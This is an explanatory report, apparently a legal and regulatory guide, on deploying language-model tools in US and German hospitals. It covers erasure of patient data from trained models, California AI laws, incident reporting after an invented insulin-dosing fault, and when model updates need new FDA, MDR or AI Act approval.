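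A model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues trained would clearly fail the EDPB's test, since anyone with an appointment reminder and access to the model could extract a patient's notes. The *Nature* study is a problem for better-protected models too. The test applies to each person, so a developer that reports only an average attack rate has not met it.

The opinion leaves out the two questions that matter most to hospitals: whether an Article 9 exception covers the training, and whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the data.

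#### EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* is relevant to training data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the shareholders and creditors.

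Coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains. But the EU Court of Justice also held that the body collecting the data must judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time of collection, according to eucrim, a European law journal. The Munich hospital would therefore have to name the company in its privacy notice even if the coded notes were anonymous for the company.

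Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) calls the ruling welcome for AI training. The ruling may help a research institute that receives only coded notes. It would hardly help the company in the example, which handles the same patients' identifiable records to run the assistant and could match them to the coded notes. Jiang and colleagues' results also weaken the argument that removing direct identifiers from clinical notes is enough.

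### Objection and erasure after training

If a patient objects before training starts, the hospital can leave the record out. The EDPB recommends waiting for a period between collecting a training set and using it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason.

A patient may be entitled to have their data erased after training if they withdraw consent or successfully object, or if the training was unlawful, unless erasure would seriously impair research. The hospital can delete its training copy of the record, but any patient data retained in the model is harder to erase.

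**Retraining** means starting again from the original model without the patient's record. Only this method reliably removes the record's influence. It may take hours or days for a small fine-tuned model, but it is rarely practical for a foundation model. Training the existing model on more data is not enough. Li and colleagues compared the clinical guideline passages a medical model had memorised before and after further fine-tuning, and 62% to 87% were common to both versions.

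**Unlearning** adjusts a model's parameters to make it less likely to output particular text. It takes less computation than retraining, but the developer will struggle to prove that it worked. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned text by fine-tuning a model again or compressing it.

**Output filters** block answers that contain, for example, the patient's name. They work immediately but leave the model's parameters unchanged. They can miss a diagnosis that a reader could infer from the symptoms or drugs in an answer, and the hospital has to keep some of the patient's data to know what to block.

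The EDPB lists filters and unlearning among the measures that can reduce the harm to people whose data a developer uses, but it does not say that either satisfies an erasure request. Its anonymity test also covers direct access to the model, and a filter on the answers does not protect against that. If the training was unlawful, an authority can order the developer to delete part or all of the dataset, or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

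A hospital that buys a trained model also has to check where the model came from, including whether an authority or court has found that its developer broke the law. If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful. The authority can still penalise the training.

HIPAA gives patients no right to erasure. They can revoke an authorisation, but the hospital need not undo anything it did in reliance on that authorisation before it was revoked. Outside HIPAA, the FTC has made companies delete models, for example in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum over face recognition.

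### One Munich record

The patient and events here are invented. In March 2026 the Munich hospital treats a 47-year-old organ builder for pneumonia. He has HIV, and his discharge summary mentions both the HIV and his trade. Two earlier summaries contain the same passage.

The following year the hospital asks the company to fine-tune an open model for Function A on 20,000 summaries in a German data centre. The hospital relies on the Health Data Use Act, announces the project and allows six weeks for objections, but the patient misses the deadline. Software replaces names with codes and removes addresses and exact dates, but leaves the patient's occupation, "organ builder", in the text. The passage about his HIV appears three times in the data and the training makes three passes, so the model is trained on it nine times. The hospital tests the model on a sample of patients that doesn't include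 him, finds no leaks and puts it into use.

He later reads about the project, objects and asks the hospital to erase his data. The hospital normally has one month to respond. It keeps the original medical record, because German law requires hospitals to retain records for ten years after treatment. It uses the key to find his three summaries in the training set and deletes them, including the company's copies.

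It then tests the model with details that a colleague might know, such as his trade, the ward and the month of his stay. Several of the drafts mention HIV. The model therefore contains his personal data, whatever the earlier sample showed. The hospital blocks the relevant output that day and has the company retrain from the original open model without his summaries. The hospital repeats the test, and the company deletes every copy of the old version. Device law separately determines whether the new version needs approval.

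If the test had found nothing, the hospital could have documented the result, argued that the risk to him was insignificant, and left the model alone until its next scheduled retraining. The data protection authority might accept that argument, but the test would have covered only the attacks the hospital had thought to try.

If the company had fine-tuned the model through a vendor's API, it could not have examined the parameters or deleted the files itself. It could have retrained from the same starting point only while the vendor still offered that version.

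## What the hospital must do in use, and whom it must tell when something goes wrong

The company is responsible for the design of Functions B and C, but the hospital chooses the patients, trains the staff and often sees the mistakes first. In the US, hospitals' own duties come mainly from civil-rights law and state law. In the EU, the AI Act lists duties for deployers, most of which will not start until 2028 for medical devices.

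### Discrimination through decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. One of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tools, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. HHS's examples include flowcharts, calculators and medical-device software, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The rule therefore covers Function B even in its narrower version, which FDA might not treat as a device.

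The hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such a tool. Since 1 May 2025 it has also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

That wording suits a kidney calculator with a box for race better than a language model. Function B has no such box, but nearly every prompt mentions the patient's age and sex, and many mention a disability or the need for an interpreter. The hospital should assume that the duty applies and test for differences in the output, for example by running the same case twice with only the patient's age changed. When HHS issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about bias, and whether it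 had a process for evaluating tools. A dated record of the tests would be useful evidence.

The rule has survived two changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the gender identity parts of the wider regulation, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest. Section 92.210 is not among the struck-down sections listed in the Federal Register (2026). Then in July HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 ban on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), this change is limited to Title VI. Hospitals must still look for risky inputs and reduce the risk, regardless of intent. But HHS now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital only because a tool works less well for one racial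 group.

### The end of the federal model card

A hospital can't test for every bias itself, so it depends partly on what the maker discloses. Since January 2025, federal certification rules have required makers of health record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The disclosure requirement will end on 28 December 2026, as will the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

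The change is part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October by ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and in the end removed 14, but it still ended the model card requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety should be handled by FDA and under the non-discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed ending the requirement, and some pointed out that it was hospitals' purchasing and safety teams who read the cards.

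The commenters have the stronger argument, at least for software that FDA does not regulate, because section 92.210 requires the hospital to look for bias but does not require the developer to help. The practical solution is for the hospital to write the 31 items into the purchase contract and require an update whenever the model changes. San Diego needs such a clause for the assistant anyway, because the federal requirement covered only tools that the record vendor supplied.

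### State laws, with California in detail

California has gone further than most states in regulating AI in health care. It enacted more than twenty AI laws in late September 2026, and Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* identifies three as significant for health care. Four California laws, including one of those three, matter most for the example.

| Law | Start | Main rule |
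|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | January 2025 | Providers must label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients |
| SB 1120 | January 2025 | Insurers may not let AI make the final decision to refuse care |
| AB 489 | January 2026 | AI may not present itself as a licensed professional |
| AB 1979 | January 2027 | Providers may not let AI independently perform licensed clinical functions |

Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024), a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a voice call. Messages that a licensed provider has reviewed are exempt, according to AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*. Function A is therefore exempt if the doctor reads the discharge summary before the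 patient gets it. Function C needs the notice because nobody reviews its messages before patients receive them.

AB 489 limits how Function C can describe itself. Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* explains that the law covers titles, letters after a name and phrases that imply clinical authority. The company could call the app "insulin assistant" but not "your diabetes nurse".

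AB 1979 could affect the design. It became law on 30 September and amends two sections of the state's medical confidentiality statute, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, reports that it also bars AI from directing unlicensed staff to perform licensed functions. Licensing boards will enforce the law. The San Diego hospital can argue that a clinician makes the clinical decision in Function C by setting the doses and targets, and that the code only applies them. That argument would be much weaker if a language model chose the dose. McGuireWoods advises providers to define where automated action ends and a doctor must step in, to document that oversight, and to check their malpractice insurance and vendor contracts. The hospital should do this before January.

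California's SB 1120 regulates insurers, but it affects a hospital whenever the hospital asks an insurer to approve treatment. RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* explains that AI may help process the request but cannot make the final decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws. Evidence from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approvals suggests that human review matters. According to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and reported by Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The federal agency running the pilot sent compliance demands to four of the pilot's six vendors in the first three months.

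Some states restrict AI in therapy much more tightly. Since August 2025 Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Limbic, whose AI voice agent is in FDA's TEMPO pilot, would still have to check these laws state by state. Texas's disclosure law is broader. Since January 2026 it has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

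### The hospital's duties in Munich

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26, so the Munich hospital's duties under it start on the same day as the company's. Other laws already impose some of the same duties.

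| Duty | In force now | Under the AI Act from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | German rules for operating devices | Article 26(1) |
| Competent staff | German rules for operating devices | Overseers with training, authority and support |
| Human oversight | Doctors' professional duties and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions | Assigned to named people |
| Logs | GDPR limits on storage and security | Keep logs under the hospital's control for at least six months |
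| Watch for problems | Report suspected serious incidents | Also tell the provider and suspend use if there is a risk |
| Tell patients | GDPR privacy notice | Nothing more for most devices |

Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices allows staff to use a device only for its intended purpose, and only if they have the necessary training or experience. Munich doctors who used Function B in emergencies that its instructions exclude would break this rule today. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has also made deployers responsible for their staff's understanding of AI. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendment would have replaced this duty with a task for governments, so the hospital should check the final wording.

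Article 26 requires the hospital to give the person overseeing the system the authority to overrule it and the support to do so. Having a doctor present is not enough. A junior doctor who has to justify every rejected suggestion to a head of department has less authority in practice than under the written policy.

The hospital needs logs to work out how a wrong dose came about, but the logs need not include whole conversations. They could record only the readings, the software versions and the dose. If the company keeps the logs, its contract with the hospital should give the hospital access to them.

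The Act's transparency rules did start on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must now make clear that the user is dealing with AI (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The company has this duty, so it must build the notice into Function C. National authorities enforce the rule in this case because the company and the model vendor are separate firms. The hospital's own duty to inform patients still comes from the GDPR. From December 2027, a hospital that uses an emergency triage tool listed in Annex III must also tell patients that the system helps make decisions about them.

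The transitional rule for designs already on the market in August 2028 also covers the hospital's duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities applies to deployers as well as providers, which could affect a municipal hospital.

### An incident with Function C

In this invented example, the company updates the filter that screens patients' messages to Function C. The new version deletes strings of digits that look like telephone numbers. When a patient sends several glucose readings in one message, the filter sometimes deletes the latest, and the dosing code uses an older, higher reading.

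Within three days, 12 patients have received too much insulin. Eleven either notice nothing or feel shaky and eat something. One loses consciousness at home, and an ambulance crew gives her glucose and takes her to hospital. While tracing the fault, an engineer finds that the company's debugging log has been on an open web server for nine days. It holds unencrypted conversations with 640 patients.

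The hospital switches off Function C and calls every patient who uses it, since others may have received a wrong dose that nobody has found yet. Reporting deadlines should not delay those calls. The table applies the same facts to each hospital separately, as though all the patients were in San Diego or all in Munich. Days are calendar days unless the table gives another unit.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
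|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Hospital | Company | 10 work days for a serious injury |
| FDA device reporting | Company | FDA | 30 days, or 5 work days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| HIPAA | Company | Hospital | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days |
| HIPAA | Hospital | Patients, HHS and local media | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days |
| California health law | Hospital | Patients and the state health department | 15 business days |
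| MDR | Company | German device authority (BfArM) | 10 days for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration, otherwise 15 |
| German device law | Hospital | BfArM | Without delay |
| GDPR | Company | Hospital | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Hospital | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| GDPR | Hospital | Patients, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| AI Act | Nobody yet | – | Duties start with the high-risk rules |

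#### The wrong doses

In San Diego, the unconscious patient has suffered a serious injury under FDA's rules because her condition was life-threatening. The hospital must report the injury to the company, and would also have to report directly to FDA if she had died. It has 10 work days to report, starting when any of its medical staff learn of the event. An emergency doctor may see low blood sugar in a diabetic patient and consider it routine, so the hospital has to make sure staff ask about the app.

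Unlike the hospital, the company must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, which covers the other 11 patients. A fault that could give any user an overdose probably calls for the five-day report. The five days start when the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. If the company corrects the software to reduce a health risk, it must report the correction within 10 working days, unless a device report already covers it.

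In Munich, "serious incident" includes events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, so the other 11 patients count as well. The 10-day reporting limit is safer for the company, because its risk file probably did not foresee a filter deleting a reading, which makes the deterioration unanticipated. The company could argue for the 15-day limit because low blood sugar is a known risk of insulin. If the fault posed a serious public health threat, the limit would be two days. The company must report as soon as it suspects or establishes a causal link, rather than wait for the limit. It must also send users a safety notice about the correction.

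The Commission's proposed revision of the MDR is not law. It would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days without changing the shorter limits, and would also require reports of exploited security vulnerabilities.

#### The exposed log

HIPAA presumes that the exposure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. The hospital would consider what the log contained, who could reach it, whether anyone opened it, and how far the company had reduced the risk. Server records showing no outside visits might be enough. Without them, the hospital has to notify the patients. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS at the same time as the patients, and if it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the media. For smaller breaches, the hospital has until 60 days after the end of the year to tell HHS.

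The 60-day period may start before the hospital knows about the breach, because if the company is legally the hospital's agent, its discovery counts as the hospital's. California's limit of 15 business days is much shorter, so in practice that is the deadline in San Diego. The hospital must also send a copy of the notice to the state attorney general, because more than 500 Californians are affected.

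Under the GDPR, the hospital generally becomes aware of a breach when the company tells it, and the 72 hours to report it then run through nights and weekends. The company must tell the hospital "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no number of hours for this, so the contract should set one, such as 24. The hospital may send an incomplete report and add details later. It should also inform the patients, since conversations about insulin, meals and symptoms are health data and anybody could have copied them. In Bavaria, private and public hospitals report to different authorities. German cybersecurity law also requires larger hospitals to send a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

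The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk is high. The hospital must meet the 72-hour deadline until the proposal becomes law.

#### What the AI Act will add

The provider will not have to report the wrong doses again under the AI Act. For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, while injuries are reported under the MDR. It is unclear whether an exposed log is such a breach. Under Article 26, the hospital will also have to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

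### Penalties and real cases

The maximum penalties differ enormously between laws, and the law that deals most directly with the injured patient has one of the lowest.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| FDA device rules | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |
| Section 1557 | Loss of federal funding |
| HIPAA | Just under $2.2 million a year for violations of one provision |
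| California health law | $25,000 per patient, up to $250,000 per reported event |
| MDR in Germany | €30,000 for an administrative offence, with prison for serious crimes |
| GDPR, security and breach reports | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, no legal ground | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, deployer and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

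The higher figure applies under the GDPR and the AI Act, except that the AI Act applies the lower one to small firms. The FDA can impose fines for a failure to report only if the failure was significant or knowing, or put public health at risk. German public hospitals are largely exempt from GDPR fines, but the data protection authority can still order them to stop processing data. Patients can also claim damages, which may cost more than any of these penalties.

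Few enforcement cases concern language models in hospitals. The closest is the Texas attorney general's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for at least four Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it measured accuracy. The case rested on consumer protection law, not device law or HIPAA.

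In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that an ambient scribe had recorded his appointment without his consent and that his notes contained a false statement that he had agreed. In Europe, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to report a 2023 breach that exposed some ChatGPT users' data. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

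The older cases are more relevant to the exposed log. Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid $475,000 in 2017 after it took more than three months to report the loss of paper schedules naming 836 patients. Sentara Hospitals in Virginia paid $2.175 million in 2019 after it sent 577 patients' information to wrong addresses but reported the breach for only eight, because it wrongly believed that a disclosure without a diagnosis was not a breach. In 2022 the French authority fined the software supplier Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million after a leak of medical data on nearly 500,000 people. Dedalus was a processor for medical laboratories, as the company in the example is for the Munich hospital.

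## Deciding whether a model update needs new approval

Language-model products keep changing after a regulator has authorised them, and most of the changes need no new approval. Under device law in both the United States and the EU, the need for approval depends broadly on whether a change could affect the device's safety, performance or purpose. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, as in the Function C incident, where the company had only updated a filter.

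### Kinds of change

| Change | Example in the assistant | Who might make it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Telling the model to copy doses word for word | Manufacturer | Whether the wording also affects other tasks |
| Retrieval source | Adding pathology reports or a new guideline | Manufacturer or hospital | Whether the new material includes images or signals |
| Filter | Deleting telephone numbers from messages | Manufacturer or vendor | Whether it removes anything clinically relevant |
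| Fine-tuning | Training on the hospitals' summaries | Manufacturer | Accuracy, and what the model has memorised |
| Model version | Moving to the vendor's next release | Manufacturer or vendor | Everything the old model did |
| New use | Offering Function B in emergencies | Manufacturer, or hospital staff in practice | The intended use or purpose |

The manufacturer can test its own changes before release, but it may learn of a vendor's changes late or not at all. The vendor may point a model alias to a new version, change a default content filter or retire a version. Pinning a version protects against alias changes, but it does little about filters the vendor runs outside the model and doesn't prevent retirement.

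A hospital can also change the product. If the Munich hospital rewrote Function B's prompt to cover emergencies, it could take on the manufacturer's legal obligations under Article 16 of the MDR. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. The company should therefore limit which settings hospital staff can edit.

### The American test for a changed device

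A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a series of questions, which also apply to devices that came through the De Novo route. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, for which most changes affecting safety or effectiveness need a supplement to the approval.

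1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and no new 510(k) is likely to be necessary.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the most recently cleared device? Again, documentation is normally enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.
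4. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? If so, a new 510(k) is likely. If not, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the change.

Serious harm here includes any injury that needs professional medical treatment, so a severe overdose of insulin qualifies easily.

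A company could misclassify the faulty filter at the first question by treating the removal of telephone numbers as only a privacy or security improvement. The filter also deleted glucose readings, which affected the device in another way and created a new cause of a wrong dose, so the company should have reached question 3. Repairing the filter is easier to classify because the repair restores the cleared behaviour.

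Four of FDA's principles matter a great deal for language models. Under the first, a manufacturer that changes its device to make it significantly safer will probably need a new 510(k), since "significantly affect" covers good effects too. This principle applies to a company that adopts a new model because it makes fewer dangerous errors.

If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to file even when every routine test succeeds. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer has to reconsider a decision not to file.

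If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, FDA wants it to judge the risk by severity alone. This makes a new submission more likely for dosing software, because nobody can calculate in advance how often a new model will misinterpret what a patient says.

The manufacturer compares each new version with the device FDA last cleared, not with the previous release. It therefore has to assess the combined effect of all the small prompt edits made since clearance, even if each one looks harmless.

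The 2017 guidance predates today's language models and has no example of a model swap. Replacing a software library is an "infrastructure" change, which may need a 510(k), depending on its complexity. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need one even if the performance claims stay the same. Which of these is closer to a model swap depends on what the model does in the product. In Function B, the model produces the recommendation, so it is the core algorithm. If Function C follows UpDoc's design, the model only carries information to and from the dosing code, and the company has more room to argue that the swap is an infrastructure change.

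### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get future changes authorised along with the device. Congress gave FDA express authority for these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the device statute. A change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement does not need one if it follows the authorised plan.

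FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for devices that use AI. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan in the new version.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should state whether a person or the software will make each change, whether it will reach every customer or only some sites, and how often it is expected.

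The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the update procedure, including how to inform users, monitor the new version and restore the old one.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. These risks should include bias.

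#### What a plan cannot do

Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and FDA generally expects it to stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients the device is for. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has a plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms. The retrained model can predict deterioration before it starts, but the manufacturer may not advertise this under the plan because the plan did not include prediction.

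The manufacturer also has to follow its protocol exactly. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that is on its list but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. Departing from a plan can make the device adulterated and misbranded, the statute's terms for illegal products. The manufacturer does not have to make the changes it planned.

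Amending the plan generally requires a new submission too. FDA may accept a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a manufacturer's own device, if well-established methods exist to evaluate the amendment. If the manufacturer cannot resolve FDA's objections to a plan during the first review, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

#### Whether a plan can cover a model swap

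Hall Render sees a tension between plans that specify changes in advance and generative systems whose changes are hard to foresee. Much of the protocol is written for manufacturers that retrain their own models and can describe the new training data. A company that rents a model doesn't know what the vendor will release next year or what data it will be trained on.

But one of FDA's examples suggests a way round this. Software that assesses skin lesions has a plan for adding smartphones. The plan sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance for the software, and any phone that meets both can be added, even though the plan doesn't name it. A company could likewise specify what a replacement model must do and how well, without naming the model.

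The comparison is closest when the model's task is narrow. For Function C, a plan could require the replacement to record glucose readings, insulin doses and symptoms correctly on a fixed set of conversations, and the dosing code to stay unchanged. Function B is much harder, because a model that recommends treatments for hundreds of conditions can't be described by a short list of properties like a camera's resolution. A plan limited to one condition would have a better chance.

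The company cannot return either function to a model that the vendor has switched off, so the plan needs another fallback. Function C could replace the conversation with a form where patients enter their readings.

### What UpDoc's plan allows

UpDoc's clearance came with a PCCP, the best public example of one for a product with a conversational front end. FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, also gives five.

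| Category | Examples from FDA's summary |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range for fasting glucose, the maximum dose a clinician can set, the definition of symptoms |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, new dashboards, colours and icons |
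| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, voice commands |

Every change to UpDoc's software must pass all of its automated tests, which cover the individual parts, how they work together, and whether older features still work. Clinical experts and engineers then review the change, and UpDoc tests it with users where the risk calls for that. Imported readings must exactly match manually entered ones, and the software must convert units without error.

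UpDoc can add carbohydrate counting, for example, but it must keep the dosing logic deterministic and must not change the core clinical decision-making. The company's summary describes this category more narrowly, as expanding workflow options within the cleared dosing logic.

Neither summary lists a change of language model, system prompt or vendor. The full plan is confidential and may cover more, but judging by the published categories, a new model falls outside it. UpDoc would then have to evaluate the new model under the ordinary rules. FDA's clearance letter requires a new 510(k) for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

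The 100% rule is a sensible standard for a dose calculator, but it is harder to apply to a model that may record a spoken number correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. The manufacturer would have to define a correct result, decide how many times to repeat each test and justify any tolerance for error.

UpDoc's plan lists language support under the user interface, but adding a language can be a bigger change than that category suggests. Buttons and printed instructions mostly just need translating into Mandarin. In a voice conversation, safety also depends on whether the model understands a patient saying a glucose reading in Mandarin. The public summary gives no separate accuracy requirement for speech, so a company copying the plan should add one.

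### Changes that the vendor makes

The American 510(k) rule is written for manufacturers that decide when their devices change. It applies to a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, so the manufacturer files before releasing the new version. If a vendor points a model alias to a new version overnight, the company may already be distributing a changed device when it finds out. It would have to assess the change at once and probably suspend any high-risk function in the meantime. No FDA rule specifically requires version pinning, but it is hard to see how a company could control the design of Function C without it.

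FDA raised the question of when a model update needs new approval in an August 2026 discussion paper but did not settle it. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency distinguishes between updates or retraining by the manufacturer, continuing changes in the model itself, and updates by an outside model developer. The possible responses range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to vendors' updates. According to Covington, the agency's examples were contracts and technical controls.

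The paper suggests using the tests from the original application as a baseline. After changing the model, prompt, retrieval method or filter, the manufacturer would rerun them and compare the results. Every kind of change would then be measured the same way, though only for behaviour that the original tests covered.

#### Master files for foundation models

FDA also asked for views on voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". A master file is a confidential submission by a supplier, and FDA already accepts them for other components. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares the idea to drug capsules, where the maker of the gelatine shell may not want to share its recipe with drug makers, but FDA needs it to assess the drug.

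A model vendor could describe its model's architecture, training data, known failures, safety filters and results on health care tests in a file for FDA, and say what notice it will give of updates. A manufacturer with the vendor's permission could then refer FDA to the file. Manufacturers using the same model would not each have to submit the same information, and reviewers would see facts that the manufacturers cannot get. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

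The main weakness is that vendors have what FDA itself calls a "limited incentive to disclose", a phrase Innolitics quotes from the paper. Medical devices are a small market for the largest vendors, and a file brings extra work and scrutiny. Innolitics thinks a file could help a vendor stand out from competitors, which seems more plausible for vendors that already seek hospital customers.

A master file would also go to FDA and not to the manufacturer. If the file described a model's tendency to misread decimal points, the reviewers would know about it, but the manufacturer designing the safeguards might not. The manufacturer would still need documentation from the vendor under a contract. A master file also describes particular versions, so it would be of little use for a replacement model until the vendor updated it.

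Companies can ask their vendor about a master file without waiting for a formal policy, because the general master file programme already exists. Innolitics reports that FDA suggested using the programme during a 2024 consultation on a foundation model.

### Changes to a certified device in the European Union

In the EU, the manufacturer first assesses the change, then contacts its notified body if necessary. For class III devices, Annex IX of the MDR requires the notified body's approval before any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb software, the manufacturer must report substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. Its contract with the notified body determines which design changes it must also report. The manufacturer should read that contract before its first update, because notified bodies may have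 different expectations.

MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, is the most detailed official guidance on what counts as a significant change. It treats a changed algorithm, or software that takes over a decision from the user, as significant. Correcting an error that poses no safety risk usually is not. The guidance formally applies to older devices that still rely on certificates from before the MDR, but manufacturers can use its reasoning as a guide. By that reasoning, a new model in Function B would be significant because it changes how the software arrives at a recommendation.

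#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if only its current users will keep using it.

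It is not clear when a change "affects" compliance. A company could argue that a replacement with the same accuracy, logs and oversight does not. A notified body could answer that the new model invalidates the evidence for accuracy and robustness, so compliance has to be established again. For Function B the notified body's view is stronger, because nearly all the evidence is about the model's output.

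Article 43(4) also exempts changes planned in advance, but its wording covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A pinned model does not learn, so a planned swap does not fit that wording well. The company can instead rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes without mentioning learning. Either way, the technical documentation under Annex IV should describe the expected changes and how the company will keep the system compliant.

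#### Two laws, two answers

The MDR has no equivalent to the AI Act's exception for planned changes. Even if a notified body has reviewed a planned model swap under the AI Act, the swap may still need that body's approval as a change to the device under the MDR. MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance on the two laws, applies the AI Act's exception to medical devices, but guidance cannot add an exemption to the MDR. The company should give the notified body one description of the change, with a separate conclusion for each law.

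| | FDA | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | A possible effect on safety, performance or conditions of use, with the contract filling in the detail for lower classes | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Who reviews it | FDA | Notified body | Notified body |
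| Changes planned in advance | Exempt under an authorised PCCP | No general exemption | Not a substantial modification |

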